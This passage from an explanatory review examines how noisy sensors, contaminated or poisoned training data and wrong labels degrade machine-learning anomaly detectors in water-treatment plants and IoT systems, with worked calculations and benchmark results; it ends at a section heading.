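# Robustness of machine-learning anomaly detectors to noisy and polluted sensor data in industrial and IoT systems

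## What do anomaly detectors do with sensor data, and how does that data go wrong?

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that do not fit a system's usual behaviour. Factories, power stations, water utilities and owners of connected devices (the Internet of Things, or IoT) use it to notice faults, such as a leaking valve or a failing pump, and attacks, in which an intruder falsifies readings or issues commands. Many current detectors use machine learning to estimate what is normal from recorded data, rather than following rules written by an engineer, so they depend on those recordings. A detector's robustness is the degree to which it keeps catching real anomalies, without raising many false alarms, when some of its data is wrong.

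Industrial systems in this field are called operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term for programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The incidents it warns of include false information sent to operators to hide a change or provoke a wrong response, and unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds. A detector usually reads the same data as the operators, so false information reaches both.

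### From sensor to alarm

Much of the data in this field comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down but working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The level sensor in the plant's raw-water tank, for example, sends each reading over a network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs one stage of the plant. The PLC repeatedly reads the latest values, computes what the pumps and valves should do, and sends them commands. The reading also goes to the supervisory workstation, where operators watch the process, and to the historian, the plant's data archive. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes this chain, and according to *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the historian logs every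 sensor and actuator once a second.

The detector takes its input from the archive or from the same live feed. Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, prepare the data in a common way. They rescale each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, then cut the stream into fixed-length windows. The model gives each reading or window an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles normal operation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and someone has to investigate.

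The number can change at any point on this path. In the SWaT experiments, attackers hijacked data packets on the plant's network and altered sensor values before they reached the PLCs. The historian then stored the false values like any others. Accidental faults, such as a corroded contact or a dropped packet, have the same effect. The detector receives only the figure 500 and can check it only against the channel's own past and other channels.

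Much IoT security research studies detectors that monitor network traffic rather than sensor readings. These detectors use the number, size and timing of the packets a device sends, along with their destination addresses and protocols. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques for Internet of Things* (Rafique, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) surveys this research. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high barely affects a traffic detector, because the packets look the same. Lost packets and wrongly labelled recordings affect it much more. Results from traffic data may therefore not hold for sensor data, even though papers on both call their subject "IoT anomaly detection".

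Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A normal-only detector trains on data that its builders assume shows normal operation, and it flags departures from that. A supervised classifier trains on examples labelled as normal or as a particular kind of attack or fault. It can identify the kind of attack or fault it finds, but it needs examples of each kind and has little basis for recognising a new one. Deciding that a training period was normal labels all the data in it at once, although papers often call normal-only detectors "unsupervised" because nobody labels the individual readings.

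### The families of detector

Nearest-neighbour methods score a reading by its distance to the most similar examples in the training data. The local outlier factor (LOF), the best-known local-density method, refines this by comparing the density of points around a reading with the density around its neighbours, so that a rare but legitimate operating state does not automatically get a high anomaly score.

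An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen channel. A point that is alone after a few splits gets a high anomaly score. A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data, with a preset limit on the share of training points left outside.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few directions along which the channels vary together, as the flow into a tank and its level might. The anomaly score measures the part of a reading that those directions don't account for. An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network, which compresses the input x through a narrow layer and then reconstructs an approximation of it, x̂. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, typically the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂.

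Forecasting models predict the next readings from recent ones and score each reading by how far it is from the prediction. Graph models add a map of which sensors depend on one another, either learned or supplied by an engineer, and predict or reconstruct a sensor's value from its neighbours on that map. Density models, such as normalizing flows (a type of neural network), estimate how probable each reading is and flag the improbable ones. Zhevnenko and colleagues trained fourteen detectors, from most of the neural families, on normal data only.

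Random forests are supervised classifiers. A forest trains many decision trees, each on a different random sample of the labelled examples, and picks the class with the most votes. Random forests do very well on traffic data. One study in the survey by Rafique and colleagues used one to reach an F1 (explained below) of 0.999 on the public IoT-23 dataset.

### How to score a detector

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 windows, 50 contain an anomaly, and the detector raises 60 alarms.

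| | Window is anomalous | Window is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 930 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40/60 or 67%. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, here 40/50 or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall, here 20%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 80/110 or 0.73. It is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

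Accuracy, the share of all windows judged correctly, is 97% in this example. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%. Many of the IoT traffic studies in the survey report accuracies above 99%, which are hard to interpret without knowing the share of attacks in the test data.

All of these measures depend on the threshold. A higher threshold cuts false alarms but misses more anomalies. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the need to choose one because the curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.05 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore about eight times the random score on a dataset with 5% anomalies, but only slightly above it on one with 35%. Bad data can spoil the ranking of readings, which lowers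 AUPRC. It can also leave the ranking intact but put the threshold in the wrong place, which lowers F1 without changing AUPRC.

### The main datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The figures below for the process and server data come from descriptions by Zhevnenko and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source | Channels | Anomalies | Share of data anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
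| SWaT | water-treatment testbed | 51 | 41 attacks | 12.14% of the test part |
| WADI | water-distribution testbed connected to SWaT | 123 | 15 attacks | 5.77% |
| SKAB | water-circulation testbed | 8 | faults in 34 of 35 experiments | about 5 minutes of steady fault per 20-minute run |
| Tennessee Eastman | simulated chemical process | 52 | 28 fault types | 70% of each simulation |
| SMD | servers at an internet company | 38 for each of 28 machines | 327 anomalous periods | 4.2% |

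Many experiments use the SWaT dataset. *DAICS* (2020), which proposes a detector for industrial control systems, reports that it contains 946,722 records from 25 sensors and 26 actuators over eleven days. The training data covers seven days of normal operation, and the attacks occur in the remaining four. *DAICS* counts 36 attacks, while Zhevnenko and colleagues and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) count 41. According to *Security in Process* (2019), 26 of the 36 attacks target a single point in one stage of the plant and only four target several points in several stages, so good results on SWaT are mostly evidence of how well a detector finds narrow attacks.

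SWaT also includes recordings of the plant's network traffic, but the experiments on sensor noise use the process readings. WADI's sixteen days of readings have a gap of about two days in the middle. SMD tracks the workings of computers and contains no data from physical sensors. It appears in this literature because, like plant data, it has many channels recorded over time.

Three network traffic datasets recur in IoT studies. N-BaIoT holds traffic from nine commercial devices, such as doorbells and cameras, before and after infection with the botnet programs Mirai and BASHLITE. Edge-IIoTset comes from a testbed of IoT and industrial devices under fourteen kinds of attack, and CICIoT2023 comes from a laboratory network of 105 devices under 33 kinds. All three are labeled, so they suit supervised classifiers.

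Apart from SMD, every dataset in the table comes from a testbed or a simulation. Researchers chose the attacks and faults, when they started and how long they lasted, and the sensors were maintained. The flaws that build up in a plant over ten years are largely absent, so experimenters have to add them artificially.

### Where bad data strikes

It helps to sort bad data by the place where it does its damage, because the remedies differ.

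Training data may contain wrong values or show something other than normal operation. If a pump was already leaking during the week a plant recorded as its normal baseline, the detector learns to treat the leak as normal. Unlabeled faults or attacks in training data assumed to be clean are called contamination. When someone adds the bad examples on purpose, it is called poisoning.

Correct sensor values can have wrong labels. For example, an analyst may mistakenly mark a scan as harmless, or a script may label a whole hour as "attack" when the attack lasted only ten minutes. This label noise harms supervised classifiers. Training data is called polluted if it contains hidden anomalies, wrong labels or altered values.

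There may also be too little clean data. A new device, or a plant that has just changed its product, has no long history of normal operation, and discarding every doubtful week may leave very little data.

Finally, a detector trained on good data may receive noisy, drifting or missing values in service, which are collectively called test-time noise. A single fault can affect both live readings and later training data. For example, a level sensor that sticks in March produces test-time noise for a detector trained in February, and its readings contaminate the training set when the plant retrains the detector in April.

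The contamination ratio is the share of the final training set that is contaminated, and it depends on whether one counts readings or windows. Detectors usually train on windows, and a single bad reading contaminates the whole window around it. If each window holds 256 readings and one in every 256 readings is bad, the ratio is about 0.4% by readings but can be 100% by windows. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 74% of training windows in the TODS benchmark contain an anomaly, while only 3.66% of the individual training points are anomalous. A claim that a method tolerates "10% contamination" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the 10% refers to readings or windows.

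Whether a sensor fault counts as an anomaly also depends on who is using the detector. A maintenance team wants the detector to report the faulty sensor, while a security team sees the fault as a nuisance that may trigger false alarms or hide an attack. Detecting a stuck reading can therefore count as a success in one experiment, while another experiment treats the same reading as a disturbance.

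### The common sensor faults

Attarha and Förster, in *Sensing the Unknowns*, start from one equation for a faulty sensor. If x is the true value and y the recorded one, then

y = αx + β + η

where α is the gain, β a constant offset and η random noise. A healthy sensor has α = 1, β = 0 and very little noise. Most of the standard faults change one term of this equation, and the others replace it. In the table, t stands for time and the true level in the tank is 500 mm.

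| Fault | Recorded value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + β | β = 20 gives 520 |
| Gain error | y = αx | α = 1.1 gives 550 |
| Drift | y = x + β(t − t₀)/T, from its start at t₀ over a ramp of length T | β = 20 gives 510 halfway up the ramp |
| Added noise | y = x + η, with η drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ = 5 gives values mostly between 490 and 510 |
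| Spike | y = x + δ for one or a few readings | δ = 300 gives 800 once, then 500 again |
| Stuck value | y = c, whatever x does | 480 for hours |
| Dropout | no value, or y = 0 | a blank or a zero |

Experimenters usually express β, σ and δ as multiples of each channel's standard deviation, so that disturbances to a pH meter and a flow meter are comparable in size.

Papers don't always use the names in the table the same way. Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary in *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, with examples from real deployments, but usage still varies, most of all for drift. Attarha and Förster add a steadily growing offset, as in the table. Zhevnenko and colleagues multiply the reading by (1 + kt), or by a factor that grows with the logarithm of time. With multiplicative drift, a channel with large values drifts much more than one near zero, which hardly drifts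 at all. Two papers that report robustness to drift may therefore have tested different faults.

*Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart homes, separates fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from faults in which it keeps sending wrong data. When a sensor drops out, most detectors still need a value for it, so the software has to supply one. *Analyzing Particularities of Sensor Datasets for Supporting Data Understanding and Preparation* (Nieto, Aguilera and López-de-Ipiña, 2021) examines port data that marks faulty values with −99.9, which a program could process as a real temperature. Zhevnenko and colleagues simulate a dead sensor with zeros, but fill the real gaps in their turbine logs with the last known value, which turns a dropout into a stuck value. According to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), monitoring networks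 usually substitute a statistic from the training data, typically the channel's mean.

Some of these substitutes are harder to spot than others. A zero in raw units may be physically impossible and therefore obvious, but in rescaled data zero is the channel's training mean, so a dead sensor appears to be giving average readings.

The equation does not cover faults that affect the timing of readings instead of their values. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) groups sensor faults into value faults (drift, weakened signal, noise, spikes), availability faults (stuck and missing readings) and timing faults, in which the recording stretches or compresses a period of time. Late records and poor timestamps cause similar timing problems. Each value may be correct but matched with the wrong readings from other channels, which matters to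 any model that relies on how channels move together.

Sensor faults rarely follow a single formula, because one physical cause often produces several faults at once. Attarha and Förster note that an ageing light source in an infrared carbon-dioxide sensor can produce bias, gain error, drift or a stuck value. Dirt on a humidity sensor's polymer film can cause bias and drift, and long exposure to heat makes a thermistor drift. In Attarha and Förster's own data, readings from a worn-out humidity sensor matched no single formula, and they recommend simulating offset, gain and noise together. Most robustness experiments inject one fault at a time, which makes it clear which fault did the harm but is less realistic.

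### How common is bad data in practice?

The most direct counts come from *Sensor Faults*, in which Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan measured the share of readings with spikes, excess noise or constant values in four wireless sensor deployments. The results varied widely. Across 64 outdoor weather stations over six months, spikes affected about 0.01% of temperature readings, and the other two faults did not occur. At the Intel laboratory in Berkeley, where 54 battery-powered nodes measured temperature, close to 20% of readings were bad, nearly all from the last days, when the batteries ran down. Among nine buoys on a Californian lake, a faulty circuit board corrupted the chlorophyll readings of four, and 35% of the values from the worst one were wrong.

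Missing data was a bigger problem than wrong data at some of these sites. Only half of the Intel readings reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the fifteen nodes that lasted the whole deployment lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days.

These figures probably understate the problem. Sharma and colleagues had no independent record of the true values. They identified faults by eye and with simple rules, which find spikes and flat lines, and left out calibration errors. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high still shows a plausible daily cycle, so nobody would notice the error without a reference instrument. In the Intel case, the batteries all ran out at about the same time, which contradicts the assumption in many simulations that sensors fail independently.

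Studies of electricity meters offer larger samples. *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (Liang, 2026) compiles published error rates. The share of missing readings ranged from 0.03% in an Irish trial to 17.2% in a British research panel. In three US Army buildings it ranged from 2.6% to 30.5%, and most of the loss in the two worse buildings came in gaps of more than a week. In the British panel, 7.2% of expected daily readings had probably been stored in the wrong unit, which amounts to a very large gain error. In a study of 178,333 metered premises, 2.1% read zero for an entire year. Annotators who checked 1,413 building meters by hand marked 1.66% of the readings as anomalous. Zero readings are not necessarily errors, since a building that is empty at night may draw almost nothing.

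*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered fault-detection software reports on 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units, the boxes that regulate air to individual rooms. The software reported a room-temperature sensor fault in 46% of terminal units at some point in the records, which mostly covered a year or more. This figure counts every unit that ever had a reported fault, so it can't be compared with Sharma's shares of readings. On an average day, 30% of terminal units and 40% of air handlers had at least one reported fault of any kind, including mechanical and control faults. The software also makes mistakes, and the paper does not present its buildings as representative. Even if the true rates are much lower, a building operator who picks a random month as the "normal" baseline is likely to include some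 faulty equipment.

Heavy industry publishes less data. Zhevnenko and colleagues had access to turbogenerator logs from nuclear power plants, covering six separate cases. Before processing, even the most complete column in each case lacked between 50.1% and 81.2% of its values, and every case had between one and six columns with no values at all. Some of these gaps may be harmless, for instance if channels log at different times and the table leaves a blank wherever a channel recorded nothing. But the gaps still have to be filled before a detector can run, and Zhevnenko and colleagues filled them with the last known value, so a large part of what a model learns from such a log is repeated values that no sensor measured.

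Hidden anomalies in training data are harder to count because nobody has marked them. The few benchmarks that label their training data make a count possible. In Yahoo's collection, which mixes real web-service traffic with synthetic series, Gao and colleagues found anomalies in the training segments of 122 of the 259 series (47%), though only about 0.3% of training points were anomalous. In IOPS, another collection of web-service measurements, the training data was almost clean.

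Sources disagree about whether the training data in the industrial benchmarks contains anomalies. Zhevnenko and colleagues describe the training parts of SWaT and SMD as normal operation. *Neural Contextual Anomaly Detection for Time Series* (2021) says both contain unlabelled anomalies but doesn't say how many. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that 5% of cases in SMD are anomalous, in both the training and test data. If that is right, an SMD experiment that reports results at "0% contamination" actually starts at about 5%, and it measures only the harm from contamination added to that.

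Fault rates range from one reading in ten thousand to one in three, so no single level of pollution is realistic for every site. Benchmark designers mostly acknowledge this. Windmann and colleagues, for example, state that they chose the upper limits of their simulated faults, such as a drift of 0.75 standard deviations or a spike of 7.5, to allow comparison between datasets and did not estimate them from field data. The largest gap in the evidence concerns wrong labels, because none of these field studies measured how often operators or analysts mislabel an attack or a fault.

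## Why does bad data mislead a detector?

When the training data of a normal-only detector is contaminated, its readings come from a mixture,

(1 − e) × normal + e × anomalous,

where e is the contamination ratio. How much harm the anomalous part does depends on the method, and a detector with a single channel is enough to show the basic effect.

### A threshold that moves

Suppose normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, attack readings have a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the training mean. With clean training data, the alarm threshold is 3, and nearly every attack reading exceeds it.

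Contamination raises the mean to 6e. It also raises the variance to 1 + 36e(1 − e), because the data now contains two groups whose centres are six units apart. At e = 5%, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1.65, so the threshold rises to 5.2. At e = 10%, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 2.06, so the threshold rises to 6.8, which is above the centre of the attack.

A stronger attack would not be easier to catch. If 10% of the training data centres on μ, the mean is 0.1μ and three standard deviations are slightly more than 0.9μ. The threshold is the sum of the two, so it is above μ however large μ is.

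The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are much less affected by this. The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on normally distributed data.

| Contamination ratio | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Attack readings caught | Median + 3 MAD | Attack readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 99.9% | 3.0 | 99.9% |
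| 5% | 5.2 | 78% | 3.3 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 6.8 | 22% | 3.6 | 99.2% |
| 20% | 9.0 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 94% |
| 30% | 10.6 | almost none | 6.1 | 47% |

Masking occurs when outliers distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it. The opposite effect, in which good readings start to look like outliers, is called swamping. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates masking with five length measurements close to 6.3, one of them misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. This puts the wrong value only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, well inside the usual cutoff of 2.5. No value among n readings can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 for five readings. Measured with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, the same value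 scores 1,277.5.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, which is effectively zero in a large dataset, because a single extreme reading can move the mean any distance. The standard deviation is just as fragile. The median and the MAD both have a breakdown point of about 50%, the best that a useful estimator can achieve, and the interquartile range has one of 25%. However, Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the median is less precise than the mean when the data is clean.

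A detector with a high breakdown point can stop being useful long before its estimates break down. At 30% contamination, the median-based threshold in the table is still finite, as theory predicts, but it has doubled and misses half the attack. A perfect breakdown point is also trivial to achieve. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that a constant has a breakdown point of 1 because it ignores the data.

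The 50% also refers to whole rows of data, but sensor faults usually spoil single values. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that a small percentage of bad values can spoil a large percentage of rows. If each value in SWaT's 51 channels had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 40% of rows would contain at least one wrong value, and at about 1.4%, more than half would. Real faults tend to stay in the same few channels, so intermittent faults spoil fewer rows, but a single permanently broken sensor spoils every row.

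### Damage to the threshold and damage to the ranking

In the one-channel example, contamination does not change the order of the readings. Attack readings are still higher than nearly all normal ones, and only the threshold is wrong. An engineer with some trustworthy data could move it back to 3 and restore the detector's original performance.

Contaminated data can do more damage to a more flexible model. For example, a density model might fit the contaminated mixture perfectly, with one hump at 0 and a smaller one at 6. At 10% contamination, this model gives the centre of the attack the same probability density as a normal reading 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, so about 3.6% of normal readings look more anomalous than the centre of the attack. If the engineer sets the threshold to flag 0.27% of normal readings, the share that falls more than three standard deviations from the mean,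 the detector catches about 3% of the attack readings. Catching nearly all of them means flagging 3.6% of normal readings, or about 3,100 a day at one reading a second. No threshold avoids both problems, because the scores are in the wrong order. Recalibration can correct a poorly set threshold, but it can't change the order of the scores.

The simple detector avoids this only because a single mean and standard deviation cannot represent a second hump. For the same reason, it cannot represent a plant with two legitimate operating states, and it would miss an anomaly that fell between them.

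Some experiments separate the two kinds of damage. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) trained detectors on 47 general-purpose datasets, once with only normal rows and once with anomalies left in at each dataset's own rate. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal row. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a fall in it means damage to the ranking. The averages below are on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

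| Detector | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1 | 73.9 |
| Local outlier factor | 82.9 | 65.4 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| PCA | 76.7 | 72.5 |

The two conditions used different train-test splits, so small differences between the columns mean little. The drop for the local outlier factor is too large for the splits to explain.

Evidence from an industrial dataset supports this. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack rows to the SWaT training data of eleven normal-only detectors. They then used clean, correctly labelled data to choose a new threshold for each contaminated model, which should have repaired any damage to the threshold. The nearest-neighbour and local-density detectors still lost more than half their F1 when the added rows equalled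 only 1% of the clean data. A plant without labelled attacks for recalibration would suffer threshold damage as well.

### Neighbours and local density

The nearest-neighbour detector that Ozbek and colleagues tested scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point. Suppose an attack reading lies 6 units from the closest normal readings. If the training data contains four near-copies of the attack reading, the fifth neighbour is still a normal reading and the score stays at about 6. With a fifth copy, the score drops almost to zero.

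The number of copies matters here, not their share of the data. Ozbek and colleagues trained this detector on 50,000 rows, so five rows are only 0.01% of the data. A plant that logs once a second would store 600 rows during a ten-minute attack, many of them nearly identical, so a single unnoticed attack is more than enough to mislead the detector.

However, the copies hide only attacks that resemble them, and an attack on a different part of the plant keeps its high score. In the SWaT test, Ozbek and colleagues split the rows for this detector at random, so rows from the same attack, perhaps seconds apart, could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test data. An old attack in the archive would probably do less to hide a new one of a different kind than the SWaT result suggests.

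One remedy is to compare each point with more neighbours. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) interprets the number of neighbours, k, as the size of the largest group of points that the method can still treat as anomalous. In *ARES*, Goodge (2022) found that a neighbour-based detector generally coped better with contamination when k was larger, though the differences were small and the test used images of handwritten digits.

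A large k makes the detector less sensitive to isolated anomalies. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the exact condition in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* for single-channel data when the score is the average distance to the k nearest points. Let U be the largest gap between adjacent normal readings and δ the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. The detector ranks a lone anomaly at the edge of the data highest only if its distance from the nearest normal reading exceeds U + (k − 1)δ/2. With U = 2 and δ = 1, the anomaly must be more than 4 away for k = 5 and more than 52 away for k = 101.

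Local-density scores fail in much the same way. The local outlier factor is roughly the density of a point's neighbours divided by the point's own density, so ordinary points score close to 1. For example, normal readings might be about 0.5 apart and the attack reading 6 away from them. If density is taken as one over distance, the neighbours have a density of 2 and the attack reading has a density of 1/6, so its score is 12. If enough near-copies of the attack reading, 0.1 apart, are added to fill its neighbourhood (20 points in the SWaT experiment), the attack reading and its neighbours all have a density of 10, and its score drops to 1.

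The calculation no longer includes the distance between this cluster and the normal data. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports the same weakness in simulations, where the local outlier factor tended to misclassify some points in a distant cluster of anomalies as normal.

### PCA and one-class boundaries

PCA keeps only the directions in which the training data varies most, so hidden anomalies in that data can change which directions it keeps. If a fraction e of the training data is anomalous and lies μ units from the normal data along some direction, the anomalies add e(1 − e)μ² to the variance in that direction. The model hardly changes if the total variance in that direction stays below that of the lowest-variance direction PCA keeps.

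For example, suppose the weakest direction PCA retains has a variance of 2, and an attack shifts readings by 6 units along a discarded direction whose normal variance is 0.1. To displace the retained direction, the attack has to add more than 1.9 to the variance along the discarded one, which takes a contamination ratio of about 5.6%. If the attack shifts readings by 20 units, a ratio of about 0.5% is enough. PCA then reconstructs the attack almost perfectly. It also drops a direction in which the plant normally varies, so ordinary readings get higher anomaly scores.

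The change can also be gradual. If an attack moves the readings along retained and discarded directions together, each added row tilts the retained direction a little more towards the attack. In an example from Rousseeuw and Hubert, which uses the spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels, the outliers tilted the classical PCA model so far that a plot based on it did not reveal them.

PCA was robust in the SWaT experiment, probably because most SWaT attacks target a single point and so add little variance to the data as a whole. Attacks that change many channels at once, or one channel by a large amount, would be a harder test.

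The one-class SVM's result is more puzzling. Ozbek and colleagues set the detector to leave at most about 1% of the training points outside its boundary. At their highest contamination level, the added attack rows equalled 10% of the clean data, or 9.1% of the final training set, so at least eight-ninths of them had to fall inside the boundary. Yet the detector lost little F1. The boundary seems to have moved while the scores mostly kept their order, so the new threshold restored most of the performance. A plant that used the SVM's own boundary as its threshold might have had much worse results.

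### Isolation forests

Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, give the standard formula for an isolation forest's anomaly score,

s = 2^(−h/c(ψ)), with c(ψ) = 2H − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ,

where h is the number of splits it takes to isolate the reading, averaged over all the trees, ψ is the number of rows used to build each tree, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(ψ − 1). The term c(ψ) is the average number of splits that it takes to isolate a point among ψ points. For the usual 256 rows it is 10.2. A reading that takes 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

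Training each tree on a small random sample protects the method. If near-copies of one attack make up 1% of a 50,000-row training set, a nearest-neighbour search can use all 500 copies, but a tree built from 256 rows contains two or three. After a split separates these from the normal data, one or two more splits isolate each copy, so the attack still has a short path and a high score. At 10% contamination, a tree contains about 26 copies, and isolating one takes nearly 6 extra splits. If every tree used all 50,000 rows, the 500 copies in the 1% case would add between 11 and 12 splits.

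In *PIDForest*, Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019) ran an isolation forest on 970 random points and 30 identical anomalies, varying the sample size. The forest found the anomalies when the samples were small but stopped finding them as the samples grew. A proof by Zheng and colleagues supports this finding, at least for a single channel. When the trees use all the data, the gap needed to detect a whole group of anomalies at the edge grows with the square of the group's size, so a group twice as large has to be about four times as far away.

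Detectors that use small samples perform worse when the training data is clean, because a small sample captures normal operation only coarsely. In the comparison by Bershtman and Cohen, the isolation forest, which uses small samples, was more than five points behind nearest neighbours on clean training data.

### Autoencoders

Training adjusts an autoencoder to reduce its average squared reconstruction error, and the squaring gives rare, badly reconstructed rows disproportionate influence. If a typical normal row has a squared error of 1 and a hidden attack row has one of 36, attack rows that make up 1% of the data account for 27% of the total error. At 10% of the data, they account for 80%. Learning to reconstruct the attack can therefore greatly reduce the error, but the attack then gets a low anomaly score.

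Whether a network learns to fit the anomalies in its training data depends on its size, how long it trains and how closely the attack rows resemble one another. A narrow network that stops training early may never fit a few scattered anomalies, whereas a larger one may quickly fit a repeated attack. Forecasting models that minimise squared error have the same weakness, because a fault that follows the same course each time becomes predictable.

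An autoencoder can miss anomalies even when it is trained on clean data. Koh, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaTrendLike* that reconstruction models can generalise too well and rebuild anomalies accurately, which hides them. A poor result on contaminated data may therefore be partly due to this weakness, and only a comparison with the same model trained on clean data can show how much the contamination added.

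### Wrong labels

The direction of label errors matters as much to a supervised classifier as their number. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) distinguishes errors that are equally likely in both classes from errors whose probability depends on the class.

Let p be the probability that a reading belongs to an attack, and suppose the classifier raises an alarm when its estimate of p exceeds one half. If a share r of all labels is flipped at random, the probability that the reading is labeled an attack becomes r + (1 − 2r)p. For any r below 50%, this exceeds one half exactly when p does. With enough data, random label errors therefore make the classifier less confident but do not move its decision boundary.

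Labelling errors in one direction move the classifier's decision boundary. If analysts mislabel a share q of the attacks as normal, a reading with true attack probability p appears to have probability (1 − q)p. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the classifier raises an alarm at q = 30% only when p exceeds about 0.71, and at q = 50% or more it never does. The errors do the most harm when normal and attack readings overlap. If the two are equally common and their centres are two standard deviations apart, mislabelling 30% of the attacks raises the false-negative rate from 16% to 29%. If the centres are six standard deviations apart, the boundary moves only from 3 to 3.15 standard deviations from the normal centre, and the effect is negligible.

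Random label errors are more harmful when attacks are rare. If 50 of 1,000 examples are attacks, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 45 correct attack labels and creates 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the examples marked "attack" are normal. The ideal boundary does not move, but a real classifier has to find it from very poor labels.

Having many models vote reduces the effect of random labelling errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example is wrong about 10% of the time. If 25 trees each copied the label of a different nearby example and then voted, at least 13 of those labels would have to be wrong for the vote to be wrong, which has a probability of less than one in a million. Trees in a real random forest share much of their training data, so the benefit is smaller. Voting also doesn't correct consistent errors. If analysts have mislabelled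 60% of the examples of some attack, most trees will usually agree on the wrong answer.

A single boundary is also vulnerable if an attacker can choose which examples to alter. Park and colleagues prove that common linear classifiers, including linear SVMs, are less resilient to worst-case tampering than the best possible linear classifier. Many of these methods penalise an example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme, mislabelled examples can move the boundary a long way.

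### Noise in live readings

To see how test-time noise affects false alarms, suppose a detector reads one sensor every second and raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.27% of them exceed this limit, which causes about 230 false alarms a day.

Independent noise adds its variance to that of the normal readings. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the normal readings, the total standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12, times that of the normal readings. The old limit is then 2.68 standard deviations from the mean, and false alarms rise to about 630 a day. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the normal readings, the limit is 2.12 standard deviations from the mean, and false alarms rise to about 2,900 a day.

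A stricter limit gives fewer false alarms, but noise increases them by a much larger factor. At five standard deviations, the clean sensor would produce one false alarm about every 20 days. Adding the same noise, with a standard deviation equal to the normal one, would raise this to about 35 a day, roughly 700 times as many. The actual numbers would differ because real readings tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Even so, a very low false-alarm rate on clean data is a poor guide to the rate on noisy data.

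Recalibration solves only part of this problem. Raising the limit from 3 to 4.24 brings false alarms back to about 230 a day. But the detector then catches only 89% of readings from the attack centred on 6, down from 99.9% on the clean sensor, because the noise has made normal and attack readings overlap more. For a subtler attack centred on 3, the share caught falls from 50% to 19%.

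## What happens when attacks or faults are hidden in the "normal" training data?

The calculations above suggest which detectors contamination should harm, but measuring the harm requires an experiment. The main evidence from an industrial plant is the SWaT experiment by Ozbek and colleagues. They knew of no earlier study that had compared so many kinds of industrial detector under the same contamination.

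### Eleven detectors on one water plant

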